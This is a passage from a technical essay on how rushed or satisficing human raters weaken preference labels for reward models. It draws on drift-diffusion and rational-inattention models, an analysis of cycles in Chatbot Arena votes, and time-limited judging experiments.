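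If the gaze effect carries over to text, a long output could gain an advantage just because it takes longer to read. The formula implies the opposite for two bad outputs, because when both values are negative, looking at an option moves the evidence away from it. The snack experiment did not test this, since it paired only foods that people liked or felt neutral about.

### How well the model fits long texts

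*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, a 2024 paper on learning from choices and response times, follows common practice in adding a constant "non-decision time" for perceiving the options before weighing begins. A person can take in two pictures of snacks almost at once, but reading two long outputs takes much longer, and the time varies. If a rater with a five-minute limit spent 250 seconds reading two 500-word outputs and only then began weighing them, 50 seconds would remain. Cutting the limit by a tenth would leave 20 seconds and, by the forced-answer formula, reduce v√T by 37%. A model that treated the whole five minutes as weighing time would predict a reduction of only 5%.

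Reading and weighing overlap, and much of the evidence arrives in blocks. A false date or a broken line of code cannot affect the rater's judgement until the rater reaches it, and may then settle the comparison at once. Suppose the only difference between two outputs is one such error, equally likely to be anywhere in the text. A rater who reads half of the text and guesses if they haven't found the error will be right 75% of the time. Thinking longer about that half would not improve their accuracy, although the drift-diffusion model predicts that any extra time would.

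The best evidence on how raters read comes from *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers hired 300 people online to judge 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers, with three people for each pair. Raters moved the mouse over blurred text to reveal the words, so the researchers could record what each person read and for how long. The prompt and answers together averaged 356 words.

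Some of the results fit the model. Raters agreed less when they read for longer and moved more between sections, as one would expect if close comparisons take longer. They returned to a section they had already read in 54% of trials, which seems to show that they were still weighing the answers. They reread the answer they eventually chose in 38% of trials and the rejected one in 25%. Among those who reread anything, 74% returned to the chosen answer last. This resembles the gaze effect with snacks, but de Langis and colleagues suggest that it was a final check, in which case raters had chosen before they looked back. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), which tracked the eyes of 24 people, also found different reading patterns for preferred and non-preferred answers.

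Other results don't fit the basic model. Rereading takes extra time but was associated with higher agreement, so two kinds of slowness had opposite associations with reliability. Raters also skipped the later parts of answers disproportionately, which the model doesn't account for because it assumes that evidence arrives at the same average rate throughout the text. The study probably understates skipping in paid rating work, since the longest tenth of the examples were excluded and participants were told to read carefully. The blurred text may also have changed how they read.

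Analysts could model evidence as arriving in blocks instead of steadily, but they would have to specify where the blocks lie. Fudenberg and colleagues warn that without the assumption of normally distributed noise that accumulates steadily, the model can fit any pattern of choices and times, so its fit is not informative. For long outputs, the formulas are therefore a reasonable guide to the direction in which haste changes the fitted gap, but not to the size of the change.

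A rater who reads one output to the end before starting the other initially has evidence about only the first. If that output seems good enough, the rater may answer without comparing the two.

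## Choosing the first output that seems good enough

Economists and psychologists call choosing the first satisfactory option "satisficing". In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon objected to the usual assumption that people work out the value of every option and pick the best. He saw no evidence that anyone does this in complex choices. He suggested that people might instead divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory and, if they examine options one at a time, take the first satisfactory one. He introduced the word "satisfice" a year later.

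Simon's example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Any seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but Simon pointed out that offers may arrive one by one, so the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. This reason for settling applies less to raters, since the second output is already on the screen and they only need time to read it. Sometimes, though, reading on has no benefit. Simon mentions chess players who find a forced checkmate and don't look for another. A rater is in much the same position when the first output answers a factual question correctly and completely.

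The acceptance level, the quality at which a person stops looking, can change. Simon suggested that it rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. People may also have a separate minimum for each attribute they care about. A rater who judged outputs this way would reject a brilliant answer because of one rude sentence, and would have no preference between two answers that met every minimum.

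The psychologist Jon Krosnick applied the idea of satisficing to surveys in 1991. To answer a question well, a person has to understand it, search their memory, combine what they find into a judgement and report it. In weak satisficing, the person does all of this carelessly and may pick the first answer that seems reasonable. In strong satisficing, the person skips the memory search and the judgement, and instead gives the same rating to everything, says "don't know" or answers at random. Krosnick expected both to be more common when questions are difficult and people are less able or less motivated.

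A rater who reads the first output, finds it good and chooses it is satisficing weakly. A rater who clicks on the left-hand output without reading either output is satisficing strongly, and the resulting preference label carries no information about quality. Weak satisficing is harder to assess because the rater still rejects bad outputs.

### Two outputs

Suppose outputs A and B are both acceptable and A is better. In a share s = 0.6 of judgements, the rater reads in display order and takes the first acceptable output. In the other 40%, the rater compares the two fully and chooses A. A therefore wins every judgement when it is shown first, but only 40% of them when B is shown first. If the order is random, A wins 1 − s/2 = 70% of judgements overall.

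Random order removes the position effect from the average, since each output comes first equally often, but the fitted reward gap between A and B still shrinks. If the careful judgements favoured A 90% of the time instead of always, A's overall share would be 66%, and the fitted gap would fall from 2.20 to 0.66. If raters always chose the first output (s = 1), A and B would each win half the time and the reward model would learn to score them equally.

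How much information the labels lose depends on which outputs are acceptable. The table keeps s at 0.6 and assumes that a rater who reads both outputs and finds neither acceptable picks the better one.

| Acceptable outputs | A wins when first | A wins when second | A wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| Only A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neither | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only the first row has any errors. *Search, choice, and revealed preference* (Caplin and Dean, 2011) points out that choosing one option over another may just mean that the person didn't know a better one was available. If every rater chose the first output that seemed good enough, a reward model could still learn to separate acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones, and even to rank the unacceptable ones, but it wouldn't learn which acceptable outputs are better than others.

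This loss gets worse as the language model improves. If half of its outputs are acceptable, a quarter of randomly drawn pairs contain two acceptable outputs, and if 90% are acceptable, 81% of pairs do. Raters who get used to better outputs might raise their acceptance levels, as Simon's account suggests, which would recover some of the lost distinctions.

Differences between raters also preserve some information, but not about how much better one output is than the other. If every rater uses the rule but only 60% would settle for B, A again wins 70% of the time, whether it is slightly better than B or far better. The fitted gap therefore depends on how many raters would settle for the worse output.

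Developers can estimate s from the effect of display order. In the first row of the table, A's share differs by 60 percentage points between the two orders, which equals s. The difference is the same even if the careful judgements contain mistakes. At 90% accuracy, for example, A wins 96% of the time when shown first and 36% when shown second. Developers can also estimate s without knowing which output is better or having anyone judge a pair twice. If the order is random, the output shown first wins a share (1 + s)/2 of the comparisons, here 80%, so s is twice that share minus one. With 1,000 labels, the standard error of the estimate would be about 0.025.

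The estimate is too low if some pairs don't contain two acceptable outputs, because display order doesn't affect which output the rule selects from those pairs. If half of the pairs are like this, the estimate falls to 0.3. It also falls to 0.3 if half of the raters choose at random which output to read first, even though A's overall share stays at 70%. A small position effect is therefore weak evidence that raters compared the outputs. A large effect, like those in the real preference data covered in a later section, could also come from raters who read both outputs but favour the first for some other reason.

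### Four outputs

Suppose a rater is asked to pick the best of four outputs but takes the first acceptable one, and each output has a 60% chance of being acceptable, independently of the others. The rater chooses the first output 60% of the time. The rater reaches the second only if the first is unacceptable, so its chance of being chosen is 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%. The chances for the third and fourth are 9.6% and 3.8%. In the remaining 2.6% of cases, no output is acceptable and the rater has to choose the best of the four. A careful rater would choose each position 25% of the time if the order were random.

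If the task asks for a full ranking, the rater still has to fill the lower places after finding a good output. The top choice determines only three of the six pairwise labels from a ranking of four outputs, and eight of the 36 from a ranking of nine. If the rater fills the lower places at random, the labels that compare two unread outputs carry no information about which is better.

Leaving the lower places in display order can be worse than guessing. Suppose the first output is unacceptable and the second is good. The rater moves the second to the top and leaves the rest alone. The ranking then places the rejected first output above the third and fourth, which the rater hasn't read. Each of those has a 60% chance of being acceptable, and even an unacceptable one has an even chance of being better than the first. Each of these two labels is therefore wrong 80% of the time.

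### Experiments on when people stop

In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) tested whether people behave like this by using options whose value was objective but took effort to work out. They wrote dollar amounts as sums in words, with three or seven additions and subtractions, and asked New York University students to choose from lists of 10, 20 or 40. The students received the amounts they had chosen in two randomly drawn rounds. Although they had no time limit, 22 students missed the largest amount in almost 38% of 657 choices. On the hardest lists, with 40 long sums, they missed it 65% of the time, and their choices averaged $7.12 less than the largest amount.

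A wrong final choice doesn't show how the person searched. In another version of the experiment, 76 students could change their selection at any time, and the computer paid them for whatever they had selected at a random moment within two minutes. They didn't learn which moment until afterwards, so it made sense to switch whenever they found a larger amount. In about 90% of rounds they never switched to a smaller one, as one would expect if they worked out each sum before moving on.

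Caplin and colleagues then estimated that students stopped searching once they found an option worth at least $9.54 in lists of ten short sums, or $6.36 in lists of ten long ones, so students accepted less when each option took more work. A single acceptance level for each kind of list correctly described 78% to 90% of the decisions to stop or continue, compared with 50% for chance. A fixed search time did not fit the data, because students whose first selection was a large amount stopped quickly, while those who switched most often took longest.

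Most of the students' mistakes seem to come from options they never worked out. A model in which students looked at every option but miscalculated predicted that they would miss the largest amount on the hardest lists 44% of the time, but in this version they missed it 81% of the time. The model also predicted more switches to smaller amounts than students made. In the drift-diffusion model described in the previous section, mistakes come from noisy weighing instead.

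Fifty-three percent of the students tended to search from the top of the screen to the bottom, and they found the largest amount less often when it was further down. Position made no significant difference for the others. If raters vary in the same way, the order effect in their labels will understate how many of them stop early.

Caplin and colleagues also repeated the ordinary task with a two-minute limit and no payment for late answers, similar to the expiring tasks that some raters described. The failure rate, averaged over the six kinds of list, was 39.5%, compared with 33.7% without the limit. The increase is plausible, but the groups had only 29 and 22 students, so part of it may reflect differences between the students.

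A strict acceptance level matched behaviour much worse in an experiment with pictures of snacks. In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) gave 41 hungry students three seconds to choose from 4, 9 or 16 snacks they had rated earlier, and tracked their eye movements. Under a strict rule, the chance of ending the search should jump from zero to 100% once a snack reaches the acceptance level. Instead, it rose gradually with the snack's value and never exceeded 50%, even during the first two seconds, when students still had time to look further.

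A hybrid rule fitted better, in which the chance of stopping rises with both the time spent and the value of the best snack so far, and the person then usually picks the best snack seen. For two outputs, this rule has much the same effect as a mixture of acceptance levels. If raters stop at B with probability 0.6 when it comes first, and otherwise read A and choose it, A wins 70% of comparisons overall.

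Students looked at 83% of the snacks in sets of four but only 34.5% in sets of sixteen. Position strongly influenced which ones they saw. In sets of nine, the snack in the centre was almost 60% more likely to be chosen than similar snacks elsewhere. Reutskaja and colleagues also compared displays by how good the snacks were where each student tended to look. Students got 91% of the possible improvement over an average snack in the best quarter of displays, but only 30% in the worst quarter.

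The two experiments may have produced different results on the strict rule because looking at another snack takes about a third of a second, while working out a long sum takes real effort. Reading a long output also takes effort, so rating is closer to the sums in that way. But a rater has only two outputs to read, far less work than a student's forty sums, and neither experiment used pairs. The mouse-tracking study by de Langis and colleagues did use pairs. Its raters often reread the outputs, which looks more like comparing them than stopping early, though they had been instructed to read carefully. The share s in paid rating work is still unknown, and 0.6 is only an illustration.

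### Signs of satisficing in data work

In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) looked for satisficing among people who write training data. They hired 73 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write 1,225 multiple-choice questions about short Wikipedia passages. The instructions asked for challenging questions, but a worker could settle for the first passable one. The researchers treated little time, short questions and few keystrokes as possible signs of satisficing, and averaged each measure over all of a worker's questions.

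A fast worker may simply be skilled. To check, the researchers gave 49 of the workers puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. The scores correlated moderately with the researchers' measures of mental shortcuts, which makes skill alone a less likely explanation.

They then trained a language model on questions from the third of workers who had spent the least time, and it answered 84.3% of the remaining questions correctly. Models trained on the same number of questions from randomly chosen workers averaged 87.4%. For the workers who had put in the least effort, the figures were 85.1% and 88.6%. These drops of about three points may overstate the harm, because a model trained on the hasty workers' questions was tested only on everyone else's, so its test lacked the hasty workers' easier questions.

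The size of the effect doesn't carry over to preference labels, because a worker who writes a lazy question puts bad text into the dataset, while a rater who stops early may still choose the right output. The method of averaging signs over each worker carries over better, since Malaviya and colleagues found much weaker correlations with data quality when they treated each question separately. Even the averages were of limited use for satisficing, as time and effort correlated only weakly with how easily a worker's questions could be answered by flawed models, such as one that never saw the passage. Longer passages and the number of questions already written also didn't predict when workers would take shortcuts.

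### Why stopping early can be sensible

Simon defended satisficing on the grounds that people rarely know what further search would cost or what it would find. They can't calculate the ideal stopping point, but they can start with a high standard and adjust it as they go. Caplin and colleagues proved that a fixed acceptance level is the best rule even for someone who does know the costs and the chances, provided that the options are independent draws from the same distribution. The best level u satisfies

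average of max(z − u, 0) = c,

where z is the value of the next option and c is the cost of evaluating it. The left side is the average improvement from one more option, so the person should stop once the improvement is no longer worth the effort.

The amounts in their experiment followed an exponential distribution with a mean of $4, which gives u = 4 ln(4/c). If working out a sum is as unpleasant as losing 33 cents, the person should accept anything above about $10. If it is as unpleasant as losing 66 cents, the threshold falls to about $7.20. The students did accept less when the sums were longer, as the formula implies. They also held out for more on longer lists, although the number of options left makes no difference in the formula. Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students may have been following a rule of thumb from everyday life, where looking through a larger selection also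 teaches people what is available.

The rule can save a lot of reading. In the example of four outputs, the rater reads 1.6 of them on average and still picks the best output half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for a random choice. For the same reading time, a developer gets about two and a half times as many choices as from raters who read everything. This is useful early in training, when many outputs are bad and the main task is to weed them out. The rule is less suitable when nearly all outputs are acceptable, because the developer then needs to know which acceptable outputs are better, and the rule ignores those differences.

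The formula also assumes that the person searching benefits from the result. The students kept the money they chose and ate the snacks they picked. A rater usually earns the same fee whichever output wins, unless a quality check catches a poor choice, so the rater's best acceptance level can be far below the one the developer would want. A higher fee per comparison could lower it further, because the rater would then lose more pay from other tasks with each extra minute of reading.

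## Limited attention as a distorted measurement

Besides using an acceptance level, a rater might save effort by skimming both outputs or checking a single claim in each. The economic theory of rational inattention covers all of these by assuming that people spend limited attention where it helps them most. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) assumed that people respond to what they observe through a channel of limited capacity, much as a slow connection limits how much data a computer receives. Xing applies the theory to preference labels and asks what a reward model learns when attention varies between comparisons.

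### Accuracy against effort

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), worked out what the theory implies for a choice between a few options. The person starts with some belief about the options' values and can learn more before choosing, but information has a price. The best strategy maximises

average value of the chosen option − κ × information acquired,

where κ is the price of one unit of information. The amount of information is the average fall in the person's uncertainty, which is proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions they would expect to need.

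Choices under this strategy are partly random. For two options,

log-odds of choosing A = default + (value of A − value of B) / κ.

The default reflects how often the person would choose A across all the cases they consider possible. If the two options look equally promising at first, the default is zero and the formula is the Bradley-Terry model with every gap divided by κ.

Suppose a rater believes that the longer of two outputs is better 70% of the time, and that picking the better one is worth 2 units. If κ is 1, the formula implies that the rater picks the shorter output in 70% of the cases where it is better. If κ doubles, this falls to 16%. Once κ exceeds about 2.4, the rater doesn't read at all and always picks the longer output. When information is harder to get, choices depend less on value and more on prior belief, so haste can add a bias towards length as well as noise.

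A time limit is closer to Sims's fixed capacity than to a fixed κ, but Matějka and McKay explain that the same formula holds under fixed capacity, with κ as the value of one more unit of capacity. A shorter limit would raise κ. Matějka and McKay also show that doubling the value of every option has the same effect as halving κ, so a bonus for accuracy could increase attention without extra time.

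### Xing's formula

For each comparison, Xing writes

log-odds = η + β × reward gap,

where η is the default and β is the attention multiplier. In the theory β equals 1/κ. Xing lets it differ between pairs because some differences take more effort to find, and lets η include the effects of display order, format and anything else that catches the eye.

Xing adopts this formula as a simplified model without fully deriving it. The theory gives the log-odds for one particular set of facts about the outputs, but a dataset mixes many such sets, and averaging over them doesn't generally preserve the formula. The formula holds exactly if the facts are fixed but unknown to the rater beforehand, and the rater wants what the developer wants. The last condition is doubtful for a rater who is paid the same whichever output wins.

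The shape of the formula also depends on the penalty the theory assigns to gathering information. Matějka and McKay say that their results "depend crucially" on this choice. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) showed that, for a given prior belief, other penalties can produce any model in which people add a random error to each option's value and pick the highest total. Rational inattention therefore makes the formula reasonable, but it is also consistent with other formulas. The drift-diffusion model supports the same shape from different assumptions, with β proportional to the decision boundary.

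Under the formula, a close pair with a reward gap of 0.2 and β at 1 has log-odds of 0.2, so the better output wins 55% of the time. A hidden pair with a gap of 4 and β at 0.05 gives the same 55%. A Bradley-Terry fit assigns both pairs a gap of 0.2, although choosing wrongly in the hidden pair could do far more harm. Xing therefore advises being especially suspicious of near-even splits on pairs that matter for safety.

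Knowing in advance which pairs have a low β would help. According to *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), for a given difference in value, options are easier to compare when they are more alike, and easiest when one is at least as good in every respect. This is only partly convincing for text. If two answers differ only in one drug dose, a rater will probably spot the difference but may still not know which dose is right.

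### A wrong ranking from correct majorities

Xing's main example has three outputs, A, B and C, with true values of 2, 1 and 0. It has no defaults, and the better output wins a majority in every pair. In the table, e is a small positive number that sets the overall strength of the preferences. The percentages are for e = 0.4.

| Pair | True gap | Attention multiplier | Log-odds | Better output wins | Fitted gap for small e |
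|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | e | e | 60% | −2/3 e |
| A and C | 2 | e/2 | e | 60% | 8/3 e |
| B and C | 1 | 5e | 5e | 88% | 10/3 e |

If raters judge each pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit gives A a score of 8/3 e, B a score of 10/3 e and C a score of 0. B ranks first, although A is better and beats it in direct comparisons.

For small log-odds, the fit is close to least squares. With C's score set to 0, it picks the scores r(A) and r(B) that minimise

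(r(A) − r(B) − e)² + r(A)² − 2e·r(A) + e² + (r(B) − 5e)².

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives 2r(A) − r(B) = 2e and 2r(B) − r(A) = 4e, which have the solution above. The reversal does not depend on the approximation, since at e = 0.4 the exact scores are about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B.

Counting wins explains the result. With 100 judgements of each pair, A wins 60 against B and 60 against C, for a total of 120. B wins only 40 against A but 88 against C, for a total of 128. The fit ranks by total wins here (the Borda rule), so B benefits from its comparison with C, which raters found easy. More labels in the same proportions wouldn't change the ranking, but comparing A with B more often can. At e = 0.4, A ranks first if raters compare A with B at least one and a half times as often as each of the other two pairs.

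This pattern could arise if B and C are two versions of the same answer and C has one wrong figure. The error would stand out beside B but not beside A, which has a different structure. Xing's numbers are somewhat extreme, though. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) describes a class of choice models in which the difficulty of comparing A and C can't exceed the sum of the difficulties for the other two pairs. If difficulty is 1/β, the example breaks this limit, since A and C have a difficulty of 2/e and the other two pairs add up to 1.2/e. But the reversal still occurs at e = 0.4 if the log-odds for A and C are raised to 5e/3, which satisfies the limit. B then has more wins, 128 to 126.

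The reversal depends only on the win rates, so it holds whether or not rational inattention explains them. For the same reason, a wrong ranking is not evidence of inattention. *AnyRank* (2026) gives an example in which one program gets full marks 70% of the time and zero otherwise, while another always scores 0.8 or 0.9. Bradley-Terry ranks the first program higher because it wins most of their comparisons, although its average score is 0.7 and the other's is 0.85.

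### The cycle test

Giving each output a single score requires the log-odds to add up. If A's log-odds against B are 1 and B's against C are 2, A's against C must be 3. Equivalently, the log-odds of A against B, B against C and C against A must sum to zero. In Xing's example, they sum to e + 5e − e = 5e. Xing proves that scores can reproduce the log-odds exactly if and only if every such loop sums to zero.

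Limited attention passes this test when β is the same for every pair, because all the log-odds shrink together. Some defaults also pass, so passing doesn't show that the scores are right. If neat formatting gives each output a fixed bonus, every loop still sums to zero, and the reward model learns the bonus as if it were value, even where the bonus puts the worse output first, as in the earlier example of the two programs.

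Developers also can't run the test on most preference data. Sun and colleagues said that each output typically enters only one comparison, which leaves no loops to check. A rater who ranks several outputs labels every pair in a loop, but a single ranking can't contradict itself, so a developer would need many raters to rank the same outputs.

When the log-odds around a loop don't sum to zero, the Bradley-Terry fit discards the part of the log-odds that no scores can represent. The cyclic share is the sum of squares of this part divided by the sum of squares of all the log-odds, with each pair weighted by its number of judgements. In the three-output example, the discarded part is 5/3 e for each pair and the cyclic share is about 31%.

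### What labels cannot separate

Suppose A beats B in 73% of a very large number of judgements, so the log-odds are about 1. All of these explanations fit the labels equally well.

| Default | Attention multiplier | Reward gap (A − B) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | A is slightly better and raters noticed |
| 0 | 0.25 | 4 | A is much better but most raters missed it |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | The outputs are equal and raters lean towards A |
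| 2 | 0.5 | −2 | B is better but raters lean towards A |

More labels would give a more precise estimate of the 73% but wouldn't favour any row. Xing proves the general result that, for any values someone assigns to the outputs and any multipliers, some set of defaults reproduces the choice probabilities exactly. A larger reward model trained on the same labels has the same problem.

If the defaults are zero, the last two rows disappear, and the majority in each pair shows which output is better as long as β is positive. In the three-output example, a developer would recover the right order from the three majorities, although the Bradley-Terry fit gets it wrong. The developer would still not know the sizes of the gaps. But the defaults may not be zero even if display order is random, because raters can still lean towards long or neatly formatted answers.

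Differences in taste cause a similar problem. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that choices between pairs can't reveal the mix of preferences among raters, and that rankings of three or more outputs are necessary. Some methods, such as those in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), estimate a multiplier for each rater, but they assume that raters share underlying scores.

### Why halving attention takes four times the labels

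Even if the developer knows β and the default, a label carries less information when β is small. The usual measure is Fisher information, which determines how precisely labels can pin down a quantity. For the reward gap, one label supplies

β² × q × (1 − q),

where q is the chance of choosing A. For a nearly even split, q(1 − q) stays close to 1/4, so halving β cuts the information to a quarter. The developer then needs about four times as many labels for the same precision.

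Xing also derives a minimum number of labels for deciding which of two outputs is better. If their rewards differ by 1 and the developer accepts a 5% chance of error, any method needs at least 325 labels when β is 0.1 and nearly 1,300 when it is 0.05. A simple majority vote would need about 1,100 and 4,300, respectively.

Hasty labels also take less time, which the formula leaves out. In the drift-diffusion model, halving the decision boundary on a close pair cuts the average deciding time to a quarter, so four hasty labels take as long to decide as one careful label. Together they also carry about as much information. The careful label is more efficient once reading time is included, because four hasty labels require four readings.

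Low attention can also mislead developers about which pairs to label next. In the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, a pair with an even split is the most informative one to label. But if the split is even because nobody noticed the difference, β is near zero and further labels from similar raters add almost nothing. Xing concludes that choosing pairs cleverly can't replace attention. Developers would have to change how raters judge the pair, for example by helping them check it.

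### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for loops in 57,477 votes on 64 language models from Chatbot Arena, treating each model as one item with one score. Ties made up 31% of the votes. After dropping them and any pair with fewer than 100 remaining votes, Xing analysed a connected set of 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

Chance produces some cyclic share even when a single score per model is correct, because observed win rates never match the true ones exactly. To find out how much, Xing fitted Bradley-Terry scores, simulated 2,000 sets of votes from them and computed the share in each. The simulated shares averaged 2.5%, and 95% of them were below 3.5%. The real share was 4.2% (p = 0.008), so the votes depart from what single scores would produce.

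The departure is small. The best Bradley-Terry fit loses 0.0034 bits per vote compared with the observed win rates, where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Xing estimates that only about 0.0013 bits of this would remain without sampling noise. No single loop stood out, and the result weakened when Xing counted ties as half wins instead of dropping them. The p-value rose to 0.06 on the same pairs, and the effect was no longer significant once sparsely compared pairs were included too. Voters who miss a difference may well press "tie", so dropping ties removes many of the votes that limited attention would explain best.

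These voters were also unpaid and had no time limit, so the case study can't show how time limits change β. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a free website where people type their own prompts, read two anonymous answers and vote. Voters who can't decide may continue the conversation or declare a tie, but they may still skim the answers.

Cycles can appear even when every voter is fully attentive. Suppose half of the prompts ask for code and half for poetry, and model A beats its older version, C, in 73% of votes on each. Against a rival model, B, C wins 98% of code votes and 2% of poetry votes, or 50% overall, while A wins 99% and 5%, or 52% overall. Judging by their results against B, A should beat C only 52% of the time, but it wins 73%. The loop doesn't sum to zero because the overall win rates average over two kinds of prompt. Averaging over voters with different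 tastes can have the same effect, and Xing acknowledges both possibilities.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in a much larger analysis of 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. It classified each pair by how closely the models were related and estimated a multiplier for each kind of pair, relative to unrelated models. The multiplier was 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

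Bakshi and colleagues see this as the opposite of what limited attention predicts, since near-copies should be hard to tell apart and so produce weaker preferences. Their objection is fair if similarity makes comparison harder. But *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* holds that similarity makes comparison easier, in which case near-copies should have a higher β and the result fits limited attention. Xing's model allows either because it has no rule for which pairs get a high β. Unless researchers set such a rule before looking at the votes, a result like this can't count as evidence for or against limited attention.

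The cause of the multipliers is also unclear from the data. Giving each model a separate score for each of 20 prompt topics did not remove them, which is some evidence against mixed prompts as the explanation, though 20 topics are a coarse division. Following Xing, Bakshi and colleagues also tried a separate multiplier for every pair. This and other flexible models based on votes alone improved predictions of new votes by at most about 0.02%, and did worse on unseen pairs. In practice, the votes contained too little information to estimate each multiplier separately.

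Uneven sampling is another possible influence. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes that Arena scoring assumes unbiased sampling, but Chiang and colleagues deliberately showed closely matched models more often. Bakshi and colleagues checked when votes were cast and found no sign that heavier sampling around a model's launch explained their multipliers.

None of this changes the leaderboard much. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for related models, no model moved by more than three places, because about 89% of votes were between unrelated models. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that Arena preferences among a selection of models did not fit a consistent order, but GPT-4 still beat every other model in the selection. Reward models could be more affected, since they often learn from comparisons between two outputs of the same language model. But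 they score outputs for a particular prompt, so a problem that comes from averaging over prompts need not affect them. In an older dataset of human choices between summaries, Bakshi and colleagues found a multiplier of 1.17 for pairs from the same model, but the effect was not clear in the training portion alone.

### Sensitivity and response time in a visual task

Xing's other case study uses an experiment, published by Tavares and colleagues in 2017, in which the true gap is known. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The gap ranged from −3 to 3, and the researchers recorded response times and eye movements.

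Sensitivity (β) varied sixfold among the participants. One step in the gap raised the log-odds of a choice by 0.45 for the least sensitive person and 2.70 for the most sensitive. With a gap of 1 and no default, the first would be right 61% of the time and the second 94%. Because information grows with β², a label from the second person on a very close pair carries 36 times as much information about the gap. The difference may come from eyesight or effort as much as from attention, and Xing's β covers all three. If different people label different pairs, β also varies between pairs.

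Gaze behaved like a default in that, for a given gap, participants were more likely to choose the bar they looked at longer. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other went with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, compared with 1.14 for a full step in the gap across all participants. As in the snack experiments, participants may also have looked longer at a bar because they had already chosen it.

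Response time carried information that the choices lacked. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the two bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference in distance was largest. One choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. One response time carried 0.035 bits about the size.

The difference between 0.035 and 0.0001 bits is less impressive than it looks. The design was symmetrical, so a choice of the left bar was about equally likely whether the gap was large or small, and a single choice gave almost no information about its size. The gap had four possible sizes, including zero, so identifying the size would take 2 bits if all four were equally common. One response time supplies 0.035 bits, less than 2% of that. Still, repeated choices can reveal only β times the gap, while response time gives separate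 evidence about the gap itself.

The task also involved no preferences. Each choice had a correct answer that participants could see within a couple of seconds, and they did not have to weigh accuracy against tone. They had nothing to read, unlike raters comparing two long outputs.

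## Experiments with time-limited judges and the models trained on their labels

The theories in the last three sections imply that people judge less accurately when they have less time. Ordinary rating records are a poor test of this because raters often take longer on harder comparisons. Experimenters have avoided this problem by setting the time themselves, in studies where people judged snacks, news articles and sets of documents. The harm from haste seems to depend on how long people need to find the relevant evidence.

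### Faster choices between snacks

Milosavljevic, Malmaud and colleagues (2010), in *The Drift Diffusion Model can account for the accuracy and reaction time*, tested whether hurrying people lowers their decision boundary, so that they settle for less evidence. Eight students at the California Institute of Technology made 750 choices between pairs of snacks in each of two sessions. They were told to answer only when sure in one session and as quickly as possible in the other, with no countdown in either.

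The students picked the snack they had rated higher 83.2% of the time when unhurried and 75.7% when hurried. Their average response time fell from 574 to 426 milliseconds. In log-odds, accuracy fell from 1.60 to 1.14, so a reward model fitted to the hurried choices would show differences in reward between snacks almost 30% smaller. But with only eight people, the drop could be chance (p = 0.09), and two of them were more accurate when hurried.

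The fitted boundary was lower under time pressure for all eight students, by at least 40% on average (p = 0.033), while the rate at which a difference in value turned into evidence hardly changed. The drift-diffusion model predicts this pattern if haste affects when people stop but not what they value. The evidence may also have become noisier, though that result was only marginally significant.

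These data give less support to the idea that the boundary falls during a single choice. A falling boundary didn't improve the fit once the model let the evidence rate vary from one choice to the next. Fudenberg and colleagues, however, found that a falling boundary improved the fit for an earlier set of snack choices.

The experiment provides little evidence about reading because each pair of pictures appeared for only 20 milliseconds in both sessions. The unhurried students therefore had more time to think but no more time to look at the pictures.

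### When a time limit does little harm

Maddalena, Basaldella and De Nart (2016) concluded in *Crowdsourcing relevance assessments* that time limits can improve judgements. They hired workers on CrowdFlower, a marketplace for small online tasks, to read news articles and rate each one's relevance to a search topic on a four-level scale. They measured quality by agreement with existing expert labels, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

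Maddalena's doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, describes four experiments. In the first, workers had no time limit and took a median of 13 seconds per article. By majority vote, American workers reached a kappa of 0.50 and Indian workers 0.47. In the third, other workers judged the same articles under a time limit. With a maximum of 30 seconds, the Americans reached 0.47 and the Indians 0.48. With a maximum of 15 seconds, they reached 0.49 and 0.50. The limits changed kappa little, perhaps because about 80% of the judgements in the first experiment had already taken less than 35 seconds.

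Much shorter limits did seem to lower scores. In the second experiment, which used different articles, American workers scored 0.52 with 15 seconds and 0.39 with three, while Indian workers scored 0.43 and 0.35. Workers always judged the three-second articles last, so practice may have hidden some of the drop.

The clearest improvement came from the fourth experiment, in which each article stayed on the screen for a fixed time and workers couldn't answer early. American workers scored 0.61 at 30 seconds, compared with 0.50 with no limit. But this rule set a minimum reading time as well as a maximum, so the improvement may have come from preventing rushed answers. Part of it may also be due to chance, since 0.61 was the highest of ten scores for different display times, and the scores for 25 and 37.5 seconds were both 0.54.

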